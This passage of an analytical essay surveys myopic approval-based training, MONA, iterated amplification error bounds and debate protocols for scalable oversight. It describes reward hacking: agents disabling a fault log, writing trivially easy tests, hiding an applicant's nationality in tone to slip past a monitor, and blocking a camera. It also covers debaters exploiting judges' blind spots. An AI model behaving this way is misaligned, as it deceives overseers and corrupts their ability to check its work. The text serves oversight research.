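In 2020, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo published a critique of myopic training, and Rohin Shah defended myopic training in the comments. Shah's main argument was that small errors in a reward function can make a catastrophic plan the best-scoring one, while small errors in approval rarely do. One example was a boat-racing game in which an AI system learned to drive in circles, which a person rating each action would not have approved of.

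The clinic shows how the two kinds of error can differ. Suppose the agent can disable the fault log. Doing so takes up staff time and lowers the first week's score by 0.3, but afterwards the manager can't see minor faults and scores every week 0.1 too high. Over the next 51 weeks the agent gains 5.1 points, far more than the 0.3 it lost, so ordinary reinforcement learning favors disabling the log. An approval-trained agent gets nothing from those 51 weeks. It will disable the log only if the manager overrates that action by at least 0.3 on the day.

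Ngo replied that a useful rating includes a forecast of outcomes, so the same flaw can return through the evaluator. An agent rewarded for collecting berries has a reason to gain power, because power helps it collect more. If a supervisor correctly forecasts which actions will lead to more berries and approves of them, the agent has the same reason to gain power. Shah answered that a supervisor who saw the agent trying to take over the world would disapprove. Ngo thought a reward function could penalize this too, if the supervisor was equally able to notice it.

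In the clinic, the flaw returns if the manager rates actions by forecasting the weekly scores they will produce. A correct forecast would include the extra 5.1 points, so the manager might approve of disabling the log without knowing why it raises the scores. To avoid this, the manager has to forecast how well the equipment will work, regardless of the scores.

Ngo also argued that forecasting could expose the supervisor to manipulation. For example, an AI system might write a novel one paragraph at a time, with a supervisor rating each paragraph, and the finished novel would contain propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest, and a sufficiently detailed prediction would include the propaganda. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but Ngo expected that it wouldn't be detailed enough to train a capable agent. A supervisor who approves particular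 nuts and bolts for a rocket, for instance, must foresee months in advance what the rocket will need.

Another participant argued that a dangerous plan would need many separate approvals. Ngo answered that they aren't separate, because the supervisor bases all of them on the same expectations. If a plan needs ten approvals and the supervisor has a 10% chance of giving each one wrongly, the plan gets through once in ten billion attempts when the errors are independent, but one time in ten when they all come from the same mistaken belief.

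Ngo's other main objection was that training on approval would make agents less capable. AlphaGo was rewarded for winning, so it could learn for itself which moves were good. A supervisor approving individual moves would have had to understand their advantages first, which Ngo thought would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Shah agreed that approval is a serious handicap when people can specify the reward correctly. But when the consequences take a century to arrive, someone has to predict them, and Shah did not trust the agent to do it.

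Shah hoped that amplification, or debates between AI systems in front of a judge, would make the evaluator more capable than the agent. He and Ngo broadly agreed that they differed on whether such an evaluator could judge actions without estimating how good their consequences would be. Shah thought it could, and Ngo doubted it.

### Turning approval into reward

Ngo supported the critique with a formula that converts any approval function M into a reward function for an ordinary, long-horizon agent:

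R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′, a′)

M(s, a) is the rating of action a in situation s. The last term is the discounted rating of the best action in the next situation. This term is subtracted from each reward, and the best later decisions add the same amount back, so the long-run total for an action is again M(s, a). The long-horizon agent therefore prefers the same actions as the approval-trained one.

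In the sterilizer example, γ = 1 and the horizon is two weeks. The best rating in the second week is 0.9 with a serviced machine and 0.6 with a worn one. The converted reward is therefore 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8 for servicing and 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9 for skipping it, which are the manager's original scores for the first week. If the manager had wrongly rated skipping at 1.8, its converted reward would be 1.2, and both agents would skip the service.

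The conversion shows that a short training horizon does not by itself rule out any behavior. A short horizon also doesn't guarantee that the agent will think only about the short term, since it may need to plan far ahead to predict which action will get the best rating. Shah accepted both points but saw no reason to convert good ratings into rewards. The agent can already learn from the ratings which actions were responsible for a good result, and after the conversion it would have to work this out again.

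The formula preserves the best actions, but errors can grow much more when converting rewards to values than when converting ratings to rewards. If every rating is within δ of the true value, the converted rewards are wrong by at most (1 + γ)δ, which is less than 2δ. But if weekly rewards are wrong by up to ε, the value of an action can be wrong by ε/(1−γ), or 50ε at γ = 0.98. In the fault-log example, an error of 0.1 a week changed the total by 5.1. Assuming that errors in approval are small is therefore much stronger than assuming that errors in reward are small, which explains part of the contrast Shah drew.

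### One horizon factor instead of two

Suppose each rating is within δ of the true value of taking that action and then acting as well as possible. By the same reasoning as in Singh and Yee's bound, a wrong choice then costs at most 2δ, and the agent can lose as much again at every later decision:

loss ≤ 2δ + γ · 2δ + γ² · 2δ + … = 2δ/(1−γ)

The standard bound for approximate value iteration has a second factor of 1/(1−γ) because errors also accumulate in the value function from round to round. At γ = 0.98, δ = 0.01 gives a bound of 1 out of 50, while ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 49 out of 50.

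This comparison is unfair because ε is the new error from one round, while δ is the error in a judgment of the entire future. A manager who misjudges every future week by 0.01 in the same direction could be wrong by 0.5 in total, in which case δ contains the second factor again.

Much depends on how long the effects of a decision last. If it makes no difference after a month whether the clinic serviced the sterilizer this week or next, then any misjudgment of later weeks affects both ratings equally and can't change the choice. The table assumes an error of 0.01 for each week in which the two options differ, with γ = 0.98:

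| How long the options differ | Largest relevant error, δ | Bound on the loss, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.01 | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 0.039 | 3.9 |
| 10 weeks | 0.091 | 9.1 |
| Forever | 0.5 | 50 |

A chain of backups that keeps all its policies has a bound of 0.98 for the same weekly error, and nobody has to look more than a week ahead. Approval therefore has no clear advantage in the worst case. If the current agent also helps with the ratings, as in approval-directed bootstrapping, its errors enter the next agent's δ, so the ratings form a chain too. The better argument for a short horizon is that an approval-trained agent has no incentive to set up situations in which its evaluator will later be wrong.

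### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues tested this argument in their work on MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They focused on *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high total reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps, such as disabling the fault log and then collecting inflated scores.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at a late step also reinforces the earlier steps that made it possible. MONA splits each run into single steps and reinforces each action only with the reward and approval for that step. Farquhar and colleagues used the same rewards for both methods in each comparison, so the difference in behavior comes from whether later rewards reinforce earlier steps.

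In one task, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught Gemini to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass, such as tests that all had the same answer.

The researchers trained each method ten times on 649 problems. The ordinary agents earned more reward, but the MONA agents wrote better code according to separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents also tried writing easy tests during training, but the later reward for passing them did not reinforce writing them. The model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, so the researchers had told it to act as a bad programmer, which may have affected what it learned.

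In a second task, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent received a reward of 1 for each match and −1 for each mismatch, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

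MONA's agents scored about 0.4, and ordinarily trained agents scored higher. A monitor hardly ever found a mention of nationality in either group's summaries, but the ordinary agents had learned to convey it through tone. In one example, for an applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary mentioned a "very low debt-to-income ratio" when the applicant was Welsh and warned of "very little disposable income" when the applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply and MONA's did not.

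The third task, Camera Dropbox, is played on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Approval in this game came from the value function of a policy that used only one box, sometimes with random noise added. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in one box and left the camera alone, while agents with longer horizons learned to block it. When approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to finish the task, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to finish it without the agent learning to block the camera.

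With a longer horizon, the evaluator needs less foresight, as in the bound for planning ahead with an imperfect value function. But the agent can then carry out any hack that pays off within that horizon. The researchers knew how many steps the hack took in this game, while the clinic's manager would have to guess how many steps a hack might take.

### When a model supplies the approval

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval in this game with a learned one. Two simple models predicted how likely an action was to belong to the intended behavior and how likely it was to belong to the hack. The difference between the two probabilities was the approval. The table compares Heath's best run with results for a neural-network agent that Heath took from the original MONA data:

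| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Scored once, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent usually failed at the task, and it could barely push a box, so it had little chance to block the camera. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most of the settings only once. Longer training might have taught it either the intended behavior or the hack.

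The result shows how much the exact approval contributed. Farquhar and colleagues had calculated the approval from a policy that already solved the task perfectly, whereas a human evaluator would have to judge actions without knowing the solution. They prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval is perfect, which corresponds to δ = 0 in the bound.

### Letting the evaluator see what happens

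Ngo considered a compromise in which the supervisor watches a whole sequence of actions and then rates each one. Seeing the consequences first makes the ratings better informed, but if the early actions mislead the supervisor about the final result, the supervisor may approve of all of them.

Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this with the loan applications. A fixed copy of the model, which did not learn during the experiment, read each summary and decided on the loan. The reward for that decision served as approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through its tone, and the fixed copy's decisions followed the hints. A one-step horizon did not prevent this because the approval already reflected the result of the second step.

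The researchers rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, evaluators approve only steps that would help them finish the task themselves, but this also limits the agent most. The researchers expect it will often be better for evaluators to predict how useful an action will be if the agent continues, without observing what it does next.

Delegating the forecast to a prediction market is riskier. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and the evaluator would approve the summary without learning why. Simulating the outcome is riskier still. The riskiest option is to wait for the real outcome and use it as the approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

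RLHS, the proposal in which customers rate a chatbot's advice after a simulated purchase, accepts more of this risk to get better ratings. How much the ratings improve depends on the simulator. Suppose the clinic loses 0.5 from a breakdown, and the simulator understates the probability of one by 10 percentage points. A manager who rates many simulated results will then overrate skipping the service by 0.05 on average, which may be a much smaller error than that of an unaided guess.

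An agent making a single purchase has few opportunities to manipulate the person who will judge it, but an agent that also controls the fault log for a simulated year has many. If the simulation showed the manager only the log, a year with the log disabled would look like a year with few faults. Simulated hindsight is therefore most useful when the main problem is that the evaluator has poor foresight, and the agent has little influence on what the evaluator will see.

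### What a short horizon gives up

MONA can do better than copying an expert. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval rating for each action equals the value of taking it and then following the expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert. If the ratings are wrong by up to δ, the agent falls short of the expert by at most 2δ/(1−γ), by the same argument as for the one-factor bound.

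But MONA gives up strategies that the evaluator can't recognize as good. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, top players at first thought AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a blunder, and only later saw that it was brilliant. A human evaluator would probably have rated it poorly. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training. In the loan task, this meant giving up reward gained through discrimination, but in Go it would have meant playing worse.

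Because of this drawback, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, in which developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking. They intended it for later systems whose strategies people might not understand well enough to check. They also warned that training against a monitor with ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to avoid detection.

A short horizon does not help when a single action fools the evaluator. An essay that reassures biased judges earns its high rating at once, so MONA would reinforce it just as ordinary training would. Steps also have to be short enough that no single one can do unacceptable harm, and that length may be hard to determine for a very capable agent. For multi-step hacks, MONA removes only the incentive that training provides. An agent could still stumble on one if the first step happened to earn high approval, or pursue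 one because of goals it already had.

### Approval without amplification

Shah's defense relied on amplification to make the evaluator capable enough. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, doubts that iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) would work well, but thinks the idea of approval may still be worth keeping.

Byrnes starts from a discussion by Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher. An agent that tries to maximize the output of a utility function may rewrite the function to give higher numbers. An agent that judges plans by its present function would see that rewrite as a bad plan. Similarly, an agent that tries to maximize a person's future verdict may deceive or brainwash the person, while one that judges plans by what the person would think of them now has a reason to reject the deception. For example, flattering the clinic's manager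 might earn a good annual verdict in December, but the manager would reject that plan if asked about it on Monday.

Byrnes sees something similar in human pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants his approval. Tricking Hugh into believing that Alex is honest might win that approval, but Alex already imagines Hugh being appalled by the plan. Byrnes thinks that an innate reward in the brain produces this reaction, and that an AI system with a similar design might have something like it. People have general intelligence, so the example suggests that this kind of approval is compatible with it.

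Demski had pointed out two problems that Byrnes does not claim to solve. First, an agent may consider billions or trillions of plans, so a learned model has to stand in for the person, and its judgments may differ from the person's. Second, the model is limited by what the person knows. If the agent is inventing a new technology, the person being modeled may not understand the ideas to be judged. Both problems increase δ, and an agent that searches a trillion plans for the highest rating is likely to find one that the learned model badly overrates.

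One commenter objected that nothing would correct the imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good. The same commenter suspected that some people do good partly because their intelligence is limited, and somebody could remove such a limit from an AI system. Another wondered whether AI systems might come to seek approval from one another instead of from people, and suggested that Alex might avoid tricking Hugh because Hugh would become an enemy if he found out. Byrnes replied that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident that nobody will ever know. Byrnes also said that the post clarified one idea and contained no plan for making AI safe.

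The second commenter also proposed partly remedying Demski's two problems by rewarding the AI system for explanations that the simulated person can understand. MONA also lets an agent explain an action before the evaluator rates it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can use the explanation to make a bad action look good.

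## The view that the sensitivity of each step decides

The evaluator who rates an approval-trained agent may rely on a chain of models, and errors can grow along that chain even if the agent's own horizon is short. Whether they grow depends on *sensitivity*, which is how much the answer to a question changes when the answers it relies on are slightly wrong. Even a careless evaluator does limited damage if every step passes on only part of the error it inherits, but if every step enlarges the error, a careful evaluator can only delay the failure.

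### Iterated amplification as value iteration

In the clinic's chain, the designers know the sensitivity in advance, because a Bellman backup multiplies inherited error by at most γ. Iterated amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help and the model then learns to give those answers directly, matches value iteration term by term:

| Value iteration | Iterated amplification |
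|---|---|
| Value function Vₙ | Distilled model X after n rounds |
| Bellman backup | Person H answering with help from copies of X |
| New error in a round, at most ε | Inexact distillation, plus H's misjudgments in splitting questions and combining replies |
| V*, which a further backup leaves unchanged | Answers that a further round would leave unchanged |

Christiano and colleagues make part of this comparison when they liken expert iteration to the Bellman update. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the Go program in similar terms. A search through possible moves improves on the network's first choice, the network learns to imitate the result, and training moves toward a *fixed point*, where further search changes nothing. Neither work derives an error bound from the comparison. The bounds below apply the analysis of value iteration to amplification by analogy and are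 not a published theorem.

The analogy is also imperfect because amplification has no stream of rewards. In the clinic, new weekly scores gradually outweigh old estimates when γ is below 1, but in amplification, if X has learned something false and H doesn't notice, no later score will correct it.

A question can also depend on several replies. A Bellman backup averages over the situations that might come next, and if each estimate is wrong by at most 0.01, so is their average. A person may combine replies in other ways. For example, if the clinic's manager adds up the expected repair costs of ten machines and every estimate is 0.01 too low, the total is 0.1 too low.

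Most importantly, nothing guarantees a discount in amplification. Designers choose γ, but the sensitivity of an amplified answer depends on how people reason. Even close relatives of value iteration can fail to shrink the gap between two estimates at every round. *Approximate Modified Policy Iteration* (2012) studies one that applies several backups with one policy before choosing the next. It proves that no way of measuring distance makes every round shrink that gap, so it has to bound the errors by other means.

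Designers can sometimes build a system so that each step shrinks earlier errors. In *Unrolled Policy Iteration for Tiny Recursive Models*, Behzadian, Daley and colleagues trained a small Sudoku solver that refines its estimate of a draft solution over several steps. They forced each step to reduce any difference between two internal states to at most 0.9 of its size. This constraint lowered the solver's success rate from 93.3% to 90.7% of puzzles, but when the solver ran for eight times as many steps as in training, its estimates drifted only about a quarter as much as they did without the constraint. Designers can't impose such a limit on how a person combines answers.

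### One factor for each round

Let e(k) be the total error after k rounds, and let L be the largest factor by which one round multiplies the error it inherits. Then

e(k+1) ≤ L · e(k) + ε

This is the recurrence for approximate value iteration with L in place of γ. If the chain starts without error, after k rounds

e(k) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

With ε = 0.01, the bound depends heavily on L:

| L | After 20 rounds | After 40 rounds |
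|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 1.87 | 73 |

At L = 1.2, the error bound after 20 rounds is 1.87. If the answers are probabilities, this bound rules nothing out, because no error can exceed 1. The bound passes 1 in round 17, and halving ε, which might mean taking twice as much care in every human judgment, delays this only to round 21. Lowering L to 1 reduces the bound after 20 rounds from 1.87 to 0.20.

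*Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (2026) derives a recurrence of this form for value iteration with neural networks. In that analysis, an ideal backup does not enlarge errors, but reconstructing a whole value function from a limited set of points can, and the bound then grows exponentially with the number of steps. Halving the length of the steps in a fixed period doubles the exponent. Clymer's chain of simulations relies on small steps, which keep each new error low but help overall only if they also bring L closer to 1.

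Part of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is about L, the factor by which each step multiplies the error it inherits. Christiano expects corrigible systems to repair some of that error. If combining answers multiplies errors by 1.2 and the system then repairs a quarter of the result, L is 1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9, so the chain is stable. L stays at 1.2 for errors the system can't detect.

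### Converging on the wrong answer

An L below 1 limits the error without removing it. Suppose the manager's bias adds 0.01 in every round and L is 0.8. The error then levels off at 0.01/(1 − 0.8) = 0.05. Between rounds 20 and 21, the answer changes by only about 0.0001. Someone who waits for the answers to settle would conclude that the chain has worked, although every answer is now about 0.05 too high. Reducing that error would take a smaller bias or a smaller L, not more rounds.

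Language models that revise their own work behave in a similar way. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Consistency*, had models solve mathematics problems repeatedly, each time with the previous solution in view and no hint about whether it was right. In their simplified account, each new attempt corrects a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. If a share p of the answers is right, the share after the next attempt is

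p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − f − b)p

Each attempt therefore multiplies the gap between current and long-run accuracy by 1 − f − b, which corresponds to L, and accuracy converges to f/(f + b). With f = 0.2 and b = 0.05, L is 0.75 and accuracy approaches 80%, so a model that starts at 50% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse.

Wu and colleagues also train a model's first attempt to resemble its later ones, a form of bootstrapping based on temporal-difference learning. For an idealized version, they prove that after n rounds of training, the first attempt is as good as the original model's attempt number n + 1, so training moves the model toward the limit of its own self-correction. Across three models, this training combined with repeated attempts raised average accuracy on competition problems by about 14 percentage points, without using any correct answers. A chain with no outside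 check can therefore improve substantially and still converge on some wrong answers.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The theory of *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue about a claim in front of a human judge, gives the most exact treatment of sensitivity for branching questions. In a recursive debate, one debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, Bob, picks one to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subclaim until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. Each debate therefore follows a single path down the tree of subclaims, whereas amplification builds an answer from the bottom of the tree up.

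*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses prime numbers to illustrate a known weakness of recursive debate, the *obfuscated arguments problem*. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. She could divide all the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges and claim that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, so they know that one subclaim is false. To find out which, they would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Her opponent, Bob, has to guess, and in a debate with six levels he would guess right at every level once in a million attempts.

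Amplification can have the same problem. If H asks ten copies of X whether their range contains a factor, each can answer "probably not" and be right nine times out of ten. H could then combine these ten reasonable answers and wrongly conclude that none of the ranges contains a factor.

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a remedy called *prover-estimator debate*, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether his figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If she is right about the direction, her reward is proportional to Bob's error, which is measured against his next estimate or, in the last round, against a human verdict. In the prime-number example, Bob can say 90% for every range. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a range without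 one, where Bob is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, he will be off by about 0.01.

But Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose Alice's claim requires ten subclaims to be true, and all ten are. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. His probability for each subclaim is off by only 0.1, but his account implies that her claim is certainly false.

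An honest Alice can therefore win only if her argument keeps small errors about the parts from causing large errors about the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step *ρ-stable* if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter which errors occur together. They write that stability "limits how rapidly errors can grow in the debate tree". For yes-or-no questions, ρ is the worst-case value of L for one step.

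This worst case is never below 1. Suppose a set of sub-answers would overturn the conclusion if they were all wrong, and that they are all wrong together with probability ε and all correct otherwise. Then each sub-answer is wrong with probability ε, and so is the conclusion. Errors can shrink from one level to the next only if they are partly independent, as the voting schemes require, or if something repairs them.

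Without stability, the protocol remains safe, because an honest Bob can still win on average against a false argument. But it loses usefulness, because an honest Alice may lose with a true one. The guarantee is also limited in practice, because the proven bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each step. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion.

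The original main theorem mistakenly defined stability through the probability of each subclaim given the others, instead of the probability of each subclaim on its own. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake, repaired the proof and joined the paper as authors.

### Measuring the sensitivity of an argument

In October 2026, the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a simpler protocol that lets Bob attack an argument for being too fragile. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob then computes the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, also written ρ because it measures the same thing as stability. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that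 subclaim.

A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has a weight of zero or more, and the weights in each sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims.

Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would correct the conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to ρ. Bob therefore picks one of the wrong ones with probability at least 1/ρ, even if he doesn't know which subclaims are false.

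Li and colleagues consider a claim that counts as true if a majority of published papers support it. Suppose there are 600 papers and Alice says 400 support the claim. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 300 do, so at least 100 of her 400 don't support it. Bob gives each of the 400 a weight of 1/100. Every sensitive block then has a weight of at least 1, and the total weight of the 400 papers is 4. So ρ = 4, and if Alice is wrong about the majority, Bob has a probability of at least 1/4 of finding an error by checking one of her 400 papers at random.

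The margin matters much more than the number of papers. With 99 papers, the figures are:

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | ρ | Chance that one random check finds an error, if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.0 | at least 51% |
| 66 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 60 | 5.5 | at least 18% |
| 50 | 50 | at least 2% |

In the last row, a single mistaken paper changes the result, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. A claim that requires all n subclaims to be true is just as fragile, with ρ = n.

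The clinic's manager would encounter both kinds of claim. "At least 40 of the 52 weeks will pass without canceled appointments" is fairly robust if Alice can show that 48 will. It fails only if she is wrong about at least nine of those 48 weeks, so ρ is 48/9, or about 5.3. "No patient will be infected in any week" fails if she is wrong about even one of the 52 weeks, so ρ is 52. Claims that a disaster will never happen often have this second form, so sensitivity tends to be highest where errors matter most.

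### The price of sensitivity

If each step has a sensitivity of at most ρ and the debate has d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so a single loss exposes a false claim, and about 290 debates would produce one with 99% probability. With 99 papers at each level, judging every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 970,000 human verdicts. But if ρ is 50 at each level, the same confidence takes about 576,000 debates, which saves little compared with judging every claim.

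Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving verdicts. To be right with 90% probability, whether the claim is true or false, a checker needs at least 0.8 × ρᵈ verdicts, or 52 in the example with ρ = 4. Whatever the checker's strategy, some sensitive block at the bottom of the tree gets few of its questions. Changing the answers in that block would change whether the claim is true, but the checker would usually see the same verdicts. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, and it applies even if Bob is honest and the checker can see the whole tree.

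A better debate protocol therefore cannot make up for a fragile argument. Alice has to find a sturdier one, perhaps with more independent evidence or a wider margin. For claims that depend on every step, such as mathematical proofs, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the proof by computer and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### When the person at the bottom is wrong

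The guarantees assume that the human verdicts at the bottom are correct. This is a strong assumption when a single loss is enough to convict Alice. If the judge errs independently in 1% of debates, an honest Alice who takes part in 290 debates has a 95% chance of losing at least one.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct. Their model instead allows a person to make mistakes while checking an AI system's argument. The person accepts the claim after enough passed checks and rejects it at the first failure. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the AI always answers adequately and the person performs each check correctly with probability 0.99, a true claim survives five checks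 at least 95% of the time, but this minimum drops to about 61% for fifty checks.

Splitting a review into parts can still help if the small checks are much easier than one large one. It is less certain whether people can judge the parts reliably. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

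Stability does not protect against systematic mistakes, because it relies on each sub-answer having only a small probability of error. If the manager always misjudges worn sterilizers, the probability of error on that question is 1, and multiplying it by ρ does not help.

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a way to handle such blind spots when nobody knows where they are. Irving assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, where ε is a share of questions and not the per-round error. Bob may choose a rule that flags up to that fraction of all possible questions. Whenever the debate reaches a flagged question, he can replace the judge's answer with any other. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every choice Bob could make. Since Bob could have flagged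 exactly the questions on which the judge is wrong, her argument also survives the judge's real errors.

Bob's rule would have to cover an enormous number of questions, so he can't write it down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it, separately for each question, whether to reject the judge's answer. Testing the copy on sampled questions would show whether it rejects too often. But the copy would need to have thought through a great deal in advance, and Irving does not know how to avoid this.

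The proposal also needs to define "a fraction of questions". It could mean a fraction of the questions people normally face or of the questions trained debaters put to the judge, and these can be very different. A manager who is wrong about one ordinary question in a thousand could be wrong about most of the questions in a debate if the debaters have learned to steer toward the questions the manager gets wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but a good record on ordinary questions is little evidence that the manager will judge those correctly. The same problem arises when a policy leads the clinic away from its training weeks.

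In a comment on the proposal, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone could determine ε by experiment, since many of the important questions have no known right answers to compare with the human ones. Dai also gave an analogy in which the human judge is replaced by an oracle that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate one particular program. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny share of all questions about programs, so Bob could flag every one of them and stay within his limit. Alice would then lose unless she could prove her claim without the oracle.

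Dai's analogy assumes that Bob chooses his rule after he has seen the question under debate, as in Irving's version with the saved copy. The clinic would have the same problem, because all the questions about its sterilizer make up far less than a thousandth of the questions people normally face. Bob could therefore throw out everything the manager knows about the sterilizer.

Irving replied only to the question of how to set ε. In some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time can give more accurate answers, which developers could use to estimate how often the usual judge is wrong if they know the distribution of questions. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little. Irving called this second option less than amazing. It sets ε just below the value at which progress stops, and the judge's true error rate may be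 higher.

### People as judges of debates

Experiments can partly answer how well people judge debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people recruited online with questions on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For each question, participants chose between a true and a false statement, read or took part in a discussion, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

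In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, a single copy argued for one statement and the participant could question it. Other groups answered a question related to the one under debate, or discussed the debate with other people or with AI models. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy. The researchers also combined the individual verdicts into group votes afterwards.

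| Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the three debate rows are statistically significant, but the change under consultancy is not. Discussion added nothing to the effect of reading the debate. In the all-human groups, 63.0% were right before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

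These results support debate, but with a wide margin for error. Of the 92 single judges, 38 were right at first and 53 after the debate, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. Some of the increase may come from the low starting point, since people who changed their answers at random would also drift toward 50%. The weighted vote is more clearly above chance. Confident verdicts were also right more often. In the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were right, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but only about 28% of verdicts were that confident.

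Debate had mixed results with AI judges, which are important for extended oversight because models take over most of the judging after the early rounds. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These models already knew many of the answers, so they had less to learn from debate.

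The experiments leave most of the theory's assumptions untested. Nobody split the claims into subclaims, so the results don't show whether people can judge the small questions at the bottom of a tree, or how sensitive real arguments are to mistakes there. The debaters were prompted rather than trained to win, so they couldn't learn which errors their judges tend to make. They also defended fixed statements, whereas the theory has to cover whichever claim a dishonest debater would find most useful. Carro and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence about average cases.

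A Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did train its debaters. On mathematics problems with known answers, a single model trained directly on an AI judge's rewards learned to convince the judge without solving the problems, and training through debate reduced this. The study had no human judges, so it does not show whether trained debaters would learn to exploit people's mistakes.

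## Which systematic misjudgments cancel and which grow with the horizon

Much of the disagreement about extended oversight comes from different views of the kind of mistakes people make. Yudkowsky expects regular mistakes that a learner can find and exploit, while Christiano expects mistakes that mostly make a system less capable. A judge who is wrong about four debates in ten could be making either kind. The harm over a long horizon depends on how the errors add up along a plan, because some systematic errors cancel over a year while others grow every week.

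### Adding up a bias along a plan

Let b(s) be the amount by which the evaluator overrates a step taken in situation s. A plan of n steps that passes through s₀, s₁ and so on then looks better than it is by

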